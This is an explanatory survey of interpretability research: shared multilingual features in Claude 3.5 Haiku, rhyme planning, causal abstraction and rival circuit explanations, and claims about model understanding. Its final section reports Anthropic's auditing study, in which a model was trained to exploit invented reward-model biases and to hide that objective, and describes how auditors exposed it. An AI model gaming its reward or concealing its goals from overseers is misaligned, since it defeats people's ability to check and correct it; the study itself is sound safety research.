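To change the operation from antonym to synonym, the researchers took synonym features from an English prompt that asked for a synonym of "small". In each of the original prompts, they suppressed the antonym features and added these synonym features. Haiku then gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. They added the features at six times their strength in the English prompt, though about four times was enough to change the answer in every language. Such strengths are unnatural, so this is weak evidence of how Haiku normally finds synonyms. But the similar threshold across languages suggests that the same mechanism produced the change in each.

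To change the adjective, the researchers replaced features for size on the word "small" with features for heat from an English prompt about "hot". Haiku then gave the antonym of "hot" in each language. To change the language, they replaced the early features that track it, and Haiku answered in the new language.

With two operations, two adjectives and three languages, there are twelve combinations:

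| | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym of "small" | Original prompt | Original prompt | Original prompt |
| Synonym of "small" | Source of the synonym features | Predicted answer | Predicted answer |
| Antonym of "hot" | Source of the heat features | Predicted answer | Predicted answer |
| Synonym of "hot" | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The four predicted answers in French and Chinese are the best evidence for recombination, because the synonym and heat features came from English prompts. The last row would require changing the operation and the adjective together.

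Arora and colleagues repeated the antonym study with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a dataset of words and languages. They found neurons for the language and the concept but no single neuron for "antonym". So an operation may be a separable part of the computation even if no single unit represents it.

### The step that the graph missed

The original graphs didn't show how "small" becomes "large". In the French circuit, the antonym features seemed to act mainly by changing where attention heads attended, and the graphs treated attention as fixed.

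Kamath and colleagues later traced this step to a limited set of heads. Features for "opposite" at the end of the prompt and features for adjectives on the earlier word helped determine where these heads attended. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features in the heads' queries, Haiku became much less likely to answer "grand" (large) and began to predict "petit" itself and similar words such as "peu" (little) and "faible" (weak).

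This also complicates the synonym experiment. Kamath and colleagues got synonyms without adding any synonym features, so suppressing the antonym features may have produced much of the earlier result. Swapping in the comparative would be a better test, because a model that had only stopped producing antonyms would be unlikely to answer "smaller". The change from "small" to "hot" doesn't have this problem, because suppressing the size features wouldn't by itself produce the antonym of "hot".

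### How much the languages share

Lindsey and colleagues also measured shared features on ordinary text. They took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each layer and pair of languages, they calculated:

overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in either version)

If each version activates 100 features and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or about 43%. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages provided a baseline, since some features are active on almost any text.

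Features were mostly specific to one language in the first and last layers and more often shared in the middle. Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was especially large for pairs that don't share an alphabet (English and Chinese, French and Chinese). This suggests that the antonym prompts weren't a special case. But as with the shared grammatical features in Llama-3-8B, a feature can be active in two languages without having the same function in both.

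Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku's representation is multilingual, but that English is still the default output. The multilingual features for saying "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages. French and Chinese answers depended more than English ones on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. English quotation marks worked mostly by suppressing features that would otherwise have pushed the answer away from English.

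English may be the default because it dominates the training text, but a model can develop shared features without it. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 20% to 90%, and another model was trained without English. They scored each feature from 0, if it was active in only one language, to 1, if it was equally active in all of them. The average score rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output, even in the model without English. A 4-layer model trained on simple stories did not show this pattern.

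Harrasse and colleagues also found early features that indicate the output language after a quotation mark, but these didn't appear consistently in other contexts. The language swap in Haiku might therefore work less well on prompts without a quoted word. In their own models, Harrasse and colleagues changed the output language through a small set of features in the final layers.

Some combinations can fail even when languages share features. Harrasse and colleagues found that the antonym circuit was incomplete in Arabic, and that adding the missing group of features restored the answer. Their tokenizer also often split Arabic words into small fragments, so the early layers had to reassemble the words before the model could use their meanings.

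### Planning a rhyme

A rhyming couplet requires a different kind of combination, because the second line has to make sense and end in a rhyme. A model could start the line and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise the rhyme.

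When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features on the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before "habit" had also changed to suit the new ending. A separate graph for the word "like" showed that this happened because the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which promote phrases such as "like a".

They also injected a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when given the "green" feature and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when given the "rabbit" feature. Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the injected word had overridden the rhyme.

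This is good evidence that features on the line break can control the last word in many contexts. The 70% figure doesn't measure how well the rest of the line leads up to that word. Some lines lead up to it well, but a poem about a bot named Claude continued with "who tried to be helpful and green". After the "rabbit" injection, another line ended in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the concept as well as the word.

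The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words.

### Two conditions for planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen set two conditions for claiming hidden planning. The first is forward planning, in which an internal representation of a word or concept must cause the model to produce it at least two tokens later. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation must cause the model to produce earlier words that prepare for that word or concept.

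An Austin feature active at "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" could meet the first condition but probably not the second, because predicting "is" doesn't require information about the capital.

Reading a future word from the activations meets neither condition. In one test, classifiers could often predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced all the activations at the end of the prompt with those from another prompt, the model introduced the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time.

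They then looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The first three tasks require a small word that depends on a later one:

| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | Someone who handles financial records is **an** accountant | The 14-billion model found "an" over 80% of the time; the two smallest always chose "a" |
| "is" or "are" | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there **is** 1 | Perfect from 8 billion parameters |
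| Spanish "el" or "la" | The Spanish for "the octopus", **el** pulpo | No model found "la" more than 60% of the time |

In the first task, the models had features for the planned noun, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where a model had failed, while multiplying random features didn't help. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all the other features fixed, so the noun features must work partly through later features, such as those for saying "an".

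The smaller models could compute that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog", so their errors weren't caused by a failure to compute the answer.

The Spanish result is a clear failure. The models had few features for the planned nouns, and changing those features had little effect. This may be partly because Qwen is weaker in Spanish, but Hanna and Ameisen argue that models acquire planning abilities piecemeal, learning the common and useful cases first. If so, a model that plans for "an accountant" may not be able to plan for nouns in general.

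The results for couplets were mixed. The researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The two largest models then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. Without intervention, the largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. These models therefore met the first condition reasonably often.

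The intervention also changed earlier words in the line, but the new words didn't make the new rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the changed one, then had the model finish each while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often after either line. The graphs also suggest that these models usually start the second line with little planning and retrieve the rhyme near the end of the line.

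A few couplets contained features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" in "in the night". When the researchers used such features to steer ordinary prose, the model sometimes wrote a suitable phrase such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only 10% of outputs contained the target word, made sense and prepared for it.

### Why another study found more planning

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found evidence of both kinds of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without using a learned dictionary. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they computed the mean activations over 85 lines for each rhyme, took the difference, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at a single token in new lines.

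Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. In one example, Gemma2 9B changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Steering at the line break, where Haiku plans its rhymes, worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, so not every model plans its rhymes there.

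To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had each model supply a new last word. With the first line gone, only the remaining words of the second line could favour the intended rhyme. Every model produced that rhyme more often than chance, and the rates were similar for steered and unsteered lines.

This test can detect a weaker effect than the one in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, where continued steering could produce the rhyme regardless of the line's content. But part of the effect may come from subject matter. A first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, which makes "light" a likely last word even if the model hasn't planned a rhyme. Steering could have the same problem if lines that share a rhyme also tend to share a subject. Researchers could check by repeating the test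 with a request for an unrhymed second line.

Maar and colleagues also tested questions whose answers need "a" or "an". In all 23 models, steering at the question mark towards a noun such as "whale" instead of "elephant" changed both the article and the noun. Both studies found that models can prepare the word just before a planned noun, and that planning is weaker in smaller models. The evidence that small models prepare a whole line of verse is less convincing.

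### What a full grid would add

Like the Texas-to-California swap, the antonym and carrot examples are selected successes, so they don't give a success rate. The sample of 25 poems is better, but it covers only two injected words, which may be unusually easy to plan for. Testing 20 words in each of the 25 poems would give 500 combinations.

Maar and colleagues came closer to a full grid by testing 20 of the 90 possible swaps among ten rhymes, all on lines they hadn't used to calculate the steering. Hanna and Ameisen ran a small but complete grid on Chinese measure words, which come between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The right measure word depends on the noun.

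The researchers wrote ten sentences that called for different measure words, with planned nouns such as "horse", "bird" and "painting". They then replaced the features for the planned noun in each sentence with those from every other sentence. The measure word changed as predicted in 20% of swaps in the least successful model and 52.2% in the most successful, which would be 18 and 47 of the 90 possible swaps. The lower figure may be too high, because if a model already gives two sentences the same measure word, a swap between them can count as a success without changing anything.

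The pattern of failures in a grid can also help explain them. If one noun fails in every sentence, the researchers may have found the wrong features for it. If every new noun fails in one sentence, something else in that sentence may determine the measure word. If the successes are mostly familiar pairings, the model may be relying on stored associations. An overall success rate of 52% could mean that about half the nouns work everywhere or that every noun works in about half the sentences, so researchers should publish the result for every combination.

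## Check whether another explanation fits the same results

Even if every swap in a grid works, a different explanation might have passed the same tests. For example, the Clock and Pizza algorithms both gave correct sums and arranged numbers in circles. Dictionaries trained from different seeds can also divide up the same activations differently.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can single out one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues apply this idea to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). If two incompatible explanations both meet a standard, that standard can't show which is right. They call two explanations incompatible only if both aim to explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

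### Matching a network to an algorithm

To ask how many explanations fit a network, researchers need a precise definition of fitting. One of the most developed is causal abstraction, under which an algorithm describes a network if the two respond in the same way to corresponding changes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trace it to an old question in philosophy. An early proposal was that a physical system carries out a computation if its states map onto the computation's states and change in step with them. Critics argued that far too many systems would qualify. Causal abstraction therefore requires the match to survive interventions:

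1. Write the proposed algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each one.
2. Choose a mapping that assigns activations in the network to each variable.
3. Take two inputs, a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it has on the source.
4. Make the same change in the network by patching in the matching activations from the source.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

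Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs agree. Even with a perfect score, more than one algorithm may fit the results. For example, a logic circuit from Geiger and colleagues receives two pairs of binary digits and outputs 1 if both pairs match or neither does. Suppose a network does this with two units. Unit 1 has the value 1 when the first pair matches, and unit 2 holds the final answer, which the output copies.

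One description, "answer early", interprets each unit on its own. In another, "two comparisons", the network checks each pair separately and then compares the results. This description maps "the first pair matches" to unit 1, and "the second pair matches" to whether the two units are equal. The table shows tests of both descriptions with the base 0,1,0,0, which sets both units to 0, and the source 0,0,0,1, which sets unit 1 to 1 and unit 2 to 0.

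| Description | Variable copied from the source | Units after the change | Predicted output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer early | First pair matches: 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer early | Final answer: 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two comparisons | First pair matches: 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two comparisons | Second pair matches: 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both descriptions succeed here and on every other pair of inputs. They differ on whether changing only "the first pair matches" means changing one unit or two. But they predict the same output for every setting of the units, so no experiment on these units can distinguish them.

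### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR.

They searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they ran every possible part of the network on its own, kept the circuits that always gave the right answer, and looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate that agreed with its activations. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 sets of labels each. In the second, they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 such mappings, with at least one for each algorithm.

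The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Median number of explanations | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Mappings from an algorithm | 8 | 3,700 |

These figures exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

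Changes to training altered how many explanations fitted a network, but did not solve the problem of several fitting at once. Networks that learned several logic functions together had fewer explanations, but learning more than about four functions brought no further decline. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the total number of labelled circuits from 107,000 to 285,000. The problem also appeared in a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones. Its last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

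However, many of these explanations are less different than the totals suggest. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list the mappings that passed the intervention test, and only four of 56 formulas for XOR had any. Two use the same neurons and differ only in whether a given neuron's high value means "both inputs are true" or "not both". The other two are also relabelled versions of each other, with a redundant extra check.

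The same network had 114,230 labelled circuits, and some of their labels differ only in cases that no input can produce. For example, one neuron receives the signals "not both" and "neither". It could be computing whether at least one of them is on, or just copying "not both". The two labels differ only if "neither" is on while "not both" is off, which is impossible. Intervention tests therefore narrowed the possibilities much more than matching outputs and activations did, but they didn't settle which neurons held each variable.

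Evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds several different circuits for the same behaviour in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but reports that they perform the same function. It doesn't establish whether this holds for circuits of learned features. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that defensible choices in the analysis lead to different circuits that aren't interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

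### When the mapping does the work

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result. If there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, any network that solves a task has a perfect match with any algorithm for that task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
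- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with room to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second assumption matters most. If every input produces unique activations, the mapping can use them to identify the input and compute what each of the algorithm's variables should be. When a swap creates a combination that no input produces, the mapping can send it to any activations that lead to the required answer. The mapping then does the same job as the tape in Block's machine, so the match is no evidence of how the network works.

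Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice. They used the task of completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, with an algorithm that tracks which of the two names is repeated. They trained mappings on Pythia-410M at different stages of the model's training. The model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex enough mapping gave nearly perfect scores at every stage, even when the weights were still random. A network with random weights can't do the task, so it violates the theorem's last assumption. The problem therefore extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

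### Restricting the mapping

An obvious response is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks whose algorithm they knew. The networks received three pairs of inputs. If P, Q and R stand for whether each pair matches, these two formulas always give the same answer:

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

Q and (P or R)

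They trained one network to use the first formula and another to use the second. With linear mappings, the formula each network was trained to use scored about 100%, while the other formula scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear mappings, the two formulas scored almost the same in each network.

The restriction worked on networks that the researchers had trained to keep the formula's variables in particular neurons, where a linear mapping could easily find them. But a language model may store some variables in a form that linear mappings miss.

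*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings can also find variables that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model records the gender of a sentence's subject on one scale, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and grammatical number on another, where negative values produce "is" and positive values produce "are". Only the number scale affects the verb. "The man next to the counter" is at (−1, −0.5), and the same phrase with "woman" is at (1, −0.5).

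If researchers patch from the second phrase into the first along a direction that combines both scales equally, the difference of 2 in gender becomes an increase of 1 on each scale. The result is (0, 0.5), and the verb changes from "is" to "are". It looks as if gender controls the verb's number. This patch works through a number signal that the model always uses, unlike patches that work through a normally inactive path, so a search for inactive paths would not detect it.

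This particular claim is false, because the model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter" when it runs normally, but other false claims may be harder to spot. The researchers used mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations and found such spurious features in real models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

### Preferring the shorter explanation

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits. That would remove the redundant check from the XOR formulas, but explanations often tie for simplest. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity could not single out one explanation, and they ask whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the model swaps the two shortest explanations, so any rule that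 respects the symmetry must rate them equally.

Simplicity also depends on how researchers describe the network. Multiplication modulo a prime looked messy when they ordered the numbers by size, but simple when they ordered them by exponent. And training may not find the shortest algorithm.

### Predicting new cases

New predictions are a better test. In their main experiments on names, Sutter and colleagues kept the training and test sentences separate, but the same names could appear in both. When they tested with entirely different names, even a complex mapping failed on the random network, so its earlier success there had apparently depended on familiar names. On the trained network, the non-linear mapping still scored perfectly and the linear one did reasonably well.

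In the experiment with P, Q and R, non-linear mappings made the wrong formula fit even on new inputs. Testing on new inputs can reveal that a mapping has memorised its examples, but another algorithm may generalise just as well. In that case, researchers need an intervention for which the two algorithms would give different results.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) regards causal abstraction as necessary for a valid explanation but in need of further theoretical support. It also points out that the definition is all or nothing, which makes it hard to apply to explanations that are only partly right. Most explanations of language models are like this, so researchers should report where the predictions fail as well as the overall score.

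### Accepting more than one explanation

Several explanations can be useful at once. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but predict the same results. Similarly, researchers can describe the same addition circuit in terms of "odd or even" neurons at one level and waves at another.

Researchers may not need to choose between two explanations that fit the same results if they only want to predict or control a model. They do need to choose if they claim to have found the algorithm that the model actually uses, because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, that claim needs evidence that singles out one algorithm. They also can't accept both explanations if one predicts that an edit will work and the other predicts that it will fail.

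### When features may not be the whole story

The rival explanations so far have all used variables that researchers could find somewhere in the network. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questions whether such variables can explain everything a model does. Smith accepts the weaker claim that models represent many things as directions. The strong claim is that the whole computation consists of such directions, usually with the assumption that each has a simple meaning.

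Smith objects that there may be no natural list of simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, it needs only six features, but a large enough dictionary might learn nine, one for each coloured shape. The longer list would hide the fact that the model combines colour with shape.

Some of a model's variables may have no meaning outside the procedure that uses them. A computer program may count how many times it has repeated a step, and a model could have a similar counter. Researchers who look only at the texts that activate this counter might never work out what it is for.

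Smith's most far-reaching objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. A chess program might always move knights correctly because many small processes work together, although no part of it explicitly encodes the rule. Smith's other example is AlphaZero, a chess program that may choose a move because of a very long search through possible moves, without any single internal state that contains the reasons.

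AlphaZero is an imperfect comparison, because its search runs outside the neural network. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and uses the example only to show that knowledge of this kind is possible. So we can't tell from the argument how much of a language model's computation features leave out. But it weakens the inference that a model must have an undiscovered feature for every fact it can recall, such as the London boroughs missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary.

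One reader replied that with existing techniques, we may be unable to tell whether the strong claim is false or is true but some features make no sense to people. Either way, finding a feature and showing that the model uses it is still good evidence about that feature. But failing to find a feature for deception, for example, would be much weaker evidence that the model can't deceive.

### What an assessor should ask for

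Someone assessing a claim about a model's algorithm should ask for at least one specific alternative explanation that fits the published results, and for an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. The researchers should write down both predictions before running it. If they fit a mapping between their explanation and the model, they should fit the same kind of mapping for the alternative, using the same data. They should publish both scores, because a score of 95% is little reason to prefer their explanation if the alternative scores 94%.

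The study of how Llama finds the month six months after August is a good example. Llama could reach February by stepping around the circle of months or by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, which corresponds to February. When the researchers copied the activation into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, a result that only the addition explanation predicts.

Sometimes no experiment can distinguish two accounts, as with the network of two units. The researchers should then claim only what both accounts share. For that network, they could say that the two units together show whether each pair matches, but not that the network compares the pairs separately.

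## Decide how much to claim and how far to rely on it

The safest claim about a circuit is that a particular feature has a particular effect in the model studied, on prompts like those tested. People usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model understands addition, or whether they can rely on its answers when nobody checks them. Circuits can help answer both questions, but knowing whether the model understands addition doesn't settle whether its unchecked answers are reliable.

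### Three kinds of understanding

Many philosophers think that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. Beckmann and Queloz ask which mechanisms in a language model could provide these connections, and distinguish three kinds of understanding.

Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which one thing appears. It requires a feature, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. A more surprising example is a feature for eyes that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, the colon in ":)" and code that draws eyes.

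A model with state-of-the-world understanding connects features to form facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. An MLP layer can store this fact if some of its weights respond to the bridge's direction and others then add the direction for "in San Francisco". To follow a changing situation, such as a game, the model also has to update its representation as it reads.

A model with principled understanding connects many facts through one rule, which requires a circuit that computes the rule. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the network that adds by rotation, which uses one procedure for every sum, including those left out of training. They call this understanding crystallized because the circuit stays fixed after training. A circuit for addition is not evidence of what they call fluid understanding, which a model would need to work out a new rule from a few examples in the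 prompt.

This scale ranks mechanisms, while the five strengths of claim about France and its capital ranked evidence. Researchers can have strong evidence for a simple concept and weak evidence for a principle.

### A crow that calls out moves

The small model trained on Othello transcripts almost always made legal moves, but this didn't show how it chose them. Beckmann and Queloz retell an analogy from Kenneth Li, who led the study of that model. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves but can't see the board. After many games, it starts calling out legal moves itself. The friends find two kinds of seed on its perch, laid out in a grid that matches their board. When they rearrange some seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new position.

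Li and colleagues trained classifiers to read the state of each of the board's 64 squares from the model's activations. Linear classifiers did badly, but nonlinear ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. A sceptic could still doubt that the model represented the board. A climate model, for example, produces jet streams without having a variable for them. A flexible enough classifier could detect them, but few people would say that the climate model understands jet streams.

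Nanda and others then used linear classifiers to identify whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. With this change, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate on every square. Both teams also altered the activations, for instance to flip or erase a disc, and the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

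The interventions are the strongest part of this evidence. Linear classifiers support only the weakest kind of claim, that the board is easy to read from the activations. Beckmann and Queloz add that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so a plot of them looks rather like the board, but they accept that this argument is incomplete. Li and colleagues had found a fainter version of the pattern in random projections of the moves, so the method may produce some of it, and nobody has shown that the model uses the layout.

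### Used in a way that explains success

Beckmann and Queloz adopt two conditions for saying that a feature represents something. The feature must play a causal role in the relevant behaviour, and the model must use it in a way that explains why the behaviour succeeds. The second condition is easy to overlook once the first is met.

The Othello model meets both. Its moves are legal because they fit the board its activations represent, and when researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, its moves fit that one.

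The evidence that Claude uses the Golden Gate Bridge feature is weaker. Beckmann and Queloz cite the steering experiment, but that experiment raised the feature far above its normal strength, and Claude failed to answer the question, saying instead that it was the bridge. To explain Claude's correct answers, they would have to show that the feature at its normal strength helps Claude answer questions about the bridge. They could remove the feature and check that Claude can no longer name the bridge's colour but can still describe the Brooklyn Bridge.

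A sceptic could accept such a result and still deny that the feature is *about* the bridge. Any system that predicts text well will contain quantities that correlate with what the text describes, and some of them will affect its output. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature and switches the heating on, but few people would say it has a concept of temperature.

One reply is that a feature, like a concept, can be misapplied. On this view, training gives the feature a function by preserving the connections that improve predictions about the bridge, so activating for something else is an error. But this does little to distinguish the feature from the thermostat, whose strip also has a function and can also malfunction. Someone who thinks concepts require perception or conscious experience won't find either in a list of features, however well researchers test them.

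A sceptic may also worry that researchers claim too much when they label a feature. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a classifier trained to detect politicians may instead detect politics, or people in general, if the researchers choose their comparison texts badly. A label's human associations can also mislead readers. If researchers call a feature "deception", readers may conclude that the model intends to deceive, although the feature might be active on any detective story in which somebody lies. A label such as "active on text that describes lying" is clumsier but describes only what the researchers tested.

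### Simple and sophisticated mechanisms side by side

Finding a good mechanism doesn't show that the model relies on it alone. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" in which memorised text, shallow shortcuts and general procedures run in parallel. For example, when Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path responds to "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of sports in general, while another responds to the name, raising the score of "basketball" and lowering those of the alternatives.

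The Othello model also combines a representation of the board with simpler rules. Some of its neurons track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common at that stage, such as those on the edge. In the last few moves, the model seems to rely less on its representation of the board, perhaps because simple rules are enough when few squares remain.

Merullo and colleagues, whose study Beckmann and Queloz review, separated these mechanisms on a larger scale. They measured how much a small change to each part of the weights raises the model's average prediction error over many texts. Changing a part that the model uses for many texts raises this average a lot, while changing a part it uses for only one memorised passage barely raises it. Removing the parts with little effect suppressed word-for-word recitation and the recall of facts, but largely preserved logical reasoning and the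 ability to answer questions from a supplied text.

Other mechanisms in a model can also override a circuit that works correctly. Researchers found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, whatever the argument is about. Yet the model was less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about apples and fruit. Mechanisms that respond to whether the premises are plausible outweighed the logical circuit.

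Beckmann and Queloz compare the result to the verdict of an enormous committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and seldom confer. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain a lot. They conclude that language models don't warrant the trust we give to a mind that works in this way.

That conclusion is a fair warning against inferring understanding from broad success, but a model can be reliable without working from a few principles. Llama's 28 arithmetic neurons each supply a partial signal, and together they usually give the right sum. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, the number of principles matters less than which mechanism determines the answer in the cases they care about. Researchers can measure that by removing each mechanism in turn and testing the model on those cases.

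### What a claim about understanding should specify

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, propose that every such claim should answer the question "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the thing it is supposed to understand. They illustrate what can go wrong with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observations. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newton's laws:

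d = ½gt²

On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%, because EQUATION's formula leaves out air resistance, while LOOK-UP's observations reflect its effects. On what Chen and colleagues call an ability-based account, understanding means performing well, so LOOK-UP might understand falling objects better. On a model-based account, understanding depends on what is inside the system, and only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time.

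Some people also require that the system have a certain kind of history, such as having learned from contact with the thing itself, or that it have conscious experience. Chen and colleagues don't choose between these accounts. They want researchers to say which one they are using, and whether they count a test result as understanding itself or only as evidence of it.

Features and circuits bear most directly on model-based claims. Test scores still matter, because a circuit that represents the right relation can still give wrong answers, as EQUATION does. For an ability-based claim, a broader test is more useful than a circuit.

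A claim also needs a precise description of the system it covers. Chen and colleagues distinguish among a general type of system, such as transformers, one trained model, a model with tools or a person's help, and the whole team of model and helpers. Most circuit studies examine one trained model. "Language models understand arithmetic" is therefore much too broad for the evidence about "_6 + _9". The evidence supports the narrower claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a reusable part for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, and that this part affected the predicted year in one citation.

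### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Researchers can test whether this evidence is useful in practice by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one such test.

The hidden objective concerned reward models. In a common form of training, a reward model scores a chatbot's answers in imitation of human judges, and the chatbot learns to get high scores. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these biases as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited biases left out of this second stage. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly, so the model had apparently acquired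 a general tendency to do whatever would score well. The researchers also trained it never to admit this tendency.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing anything about its training. They had different levels of access to the model, and three also received a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, they learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list any other behaviours with the same cause.

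The model's behaviour revealed a good deal about its objective, even though it had been trained to conceal it. It put chocolate in sushi and explained vaguely that this added depth of flavour. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors started its answer with what looked like a private note, it sometimes continued by writing that it was taking care not to mention reward models. In a separate study of auditing techniques, researchers had the model write both sides of a conversation. The user's turns, which its secrecy training hadn't covered, sometimes included questions directly about the hidden objective.

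Three of the four teams gave the right explanation. Their decisive step was finding the small part of the training data that described the biases. The team without the training data failed, but there were only four teams and their access to the model also differed, so we can't tell how much difference the data made.

One researcher on the fastest team used SAE features to find the relevant documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the text "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active features until finding one that responded to documents about reward-model biases. An ordinary search for training documents similar in meaning to the same sentence worked equally well, because the sentence and the documents are both about AI systems that misbehave. Anthropic had at first thought that the SAE method extracted knowledge the model was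 hiding, but a search by topic was enough to find the documents.

Features were more useful when the starting point was the behaviour itself. A search for documents similar to a chocolate omelette recipe finds only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote such a recipe were for reward-model biases, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. A search through documents can't provide this kind of evidence. However, the evidence comes from a model that Anthropic had built to have one hidden cause, with documents that describe it. Anthropic draws no conclusion about whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

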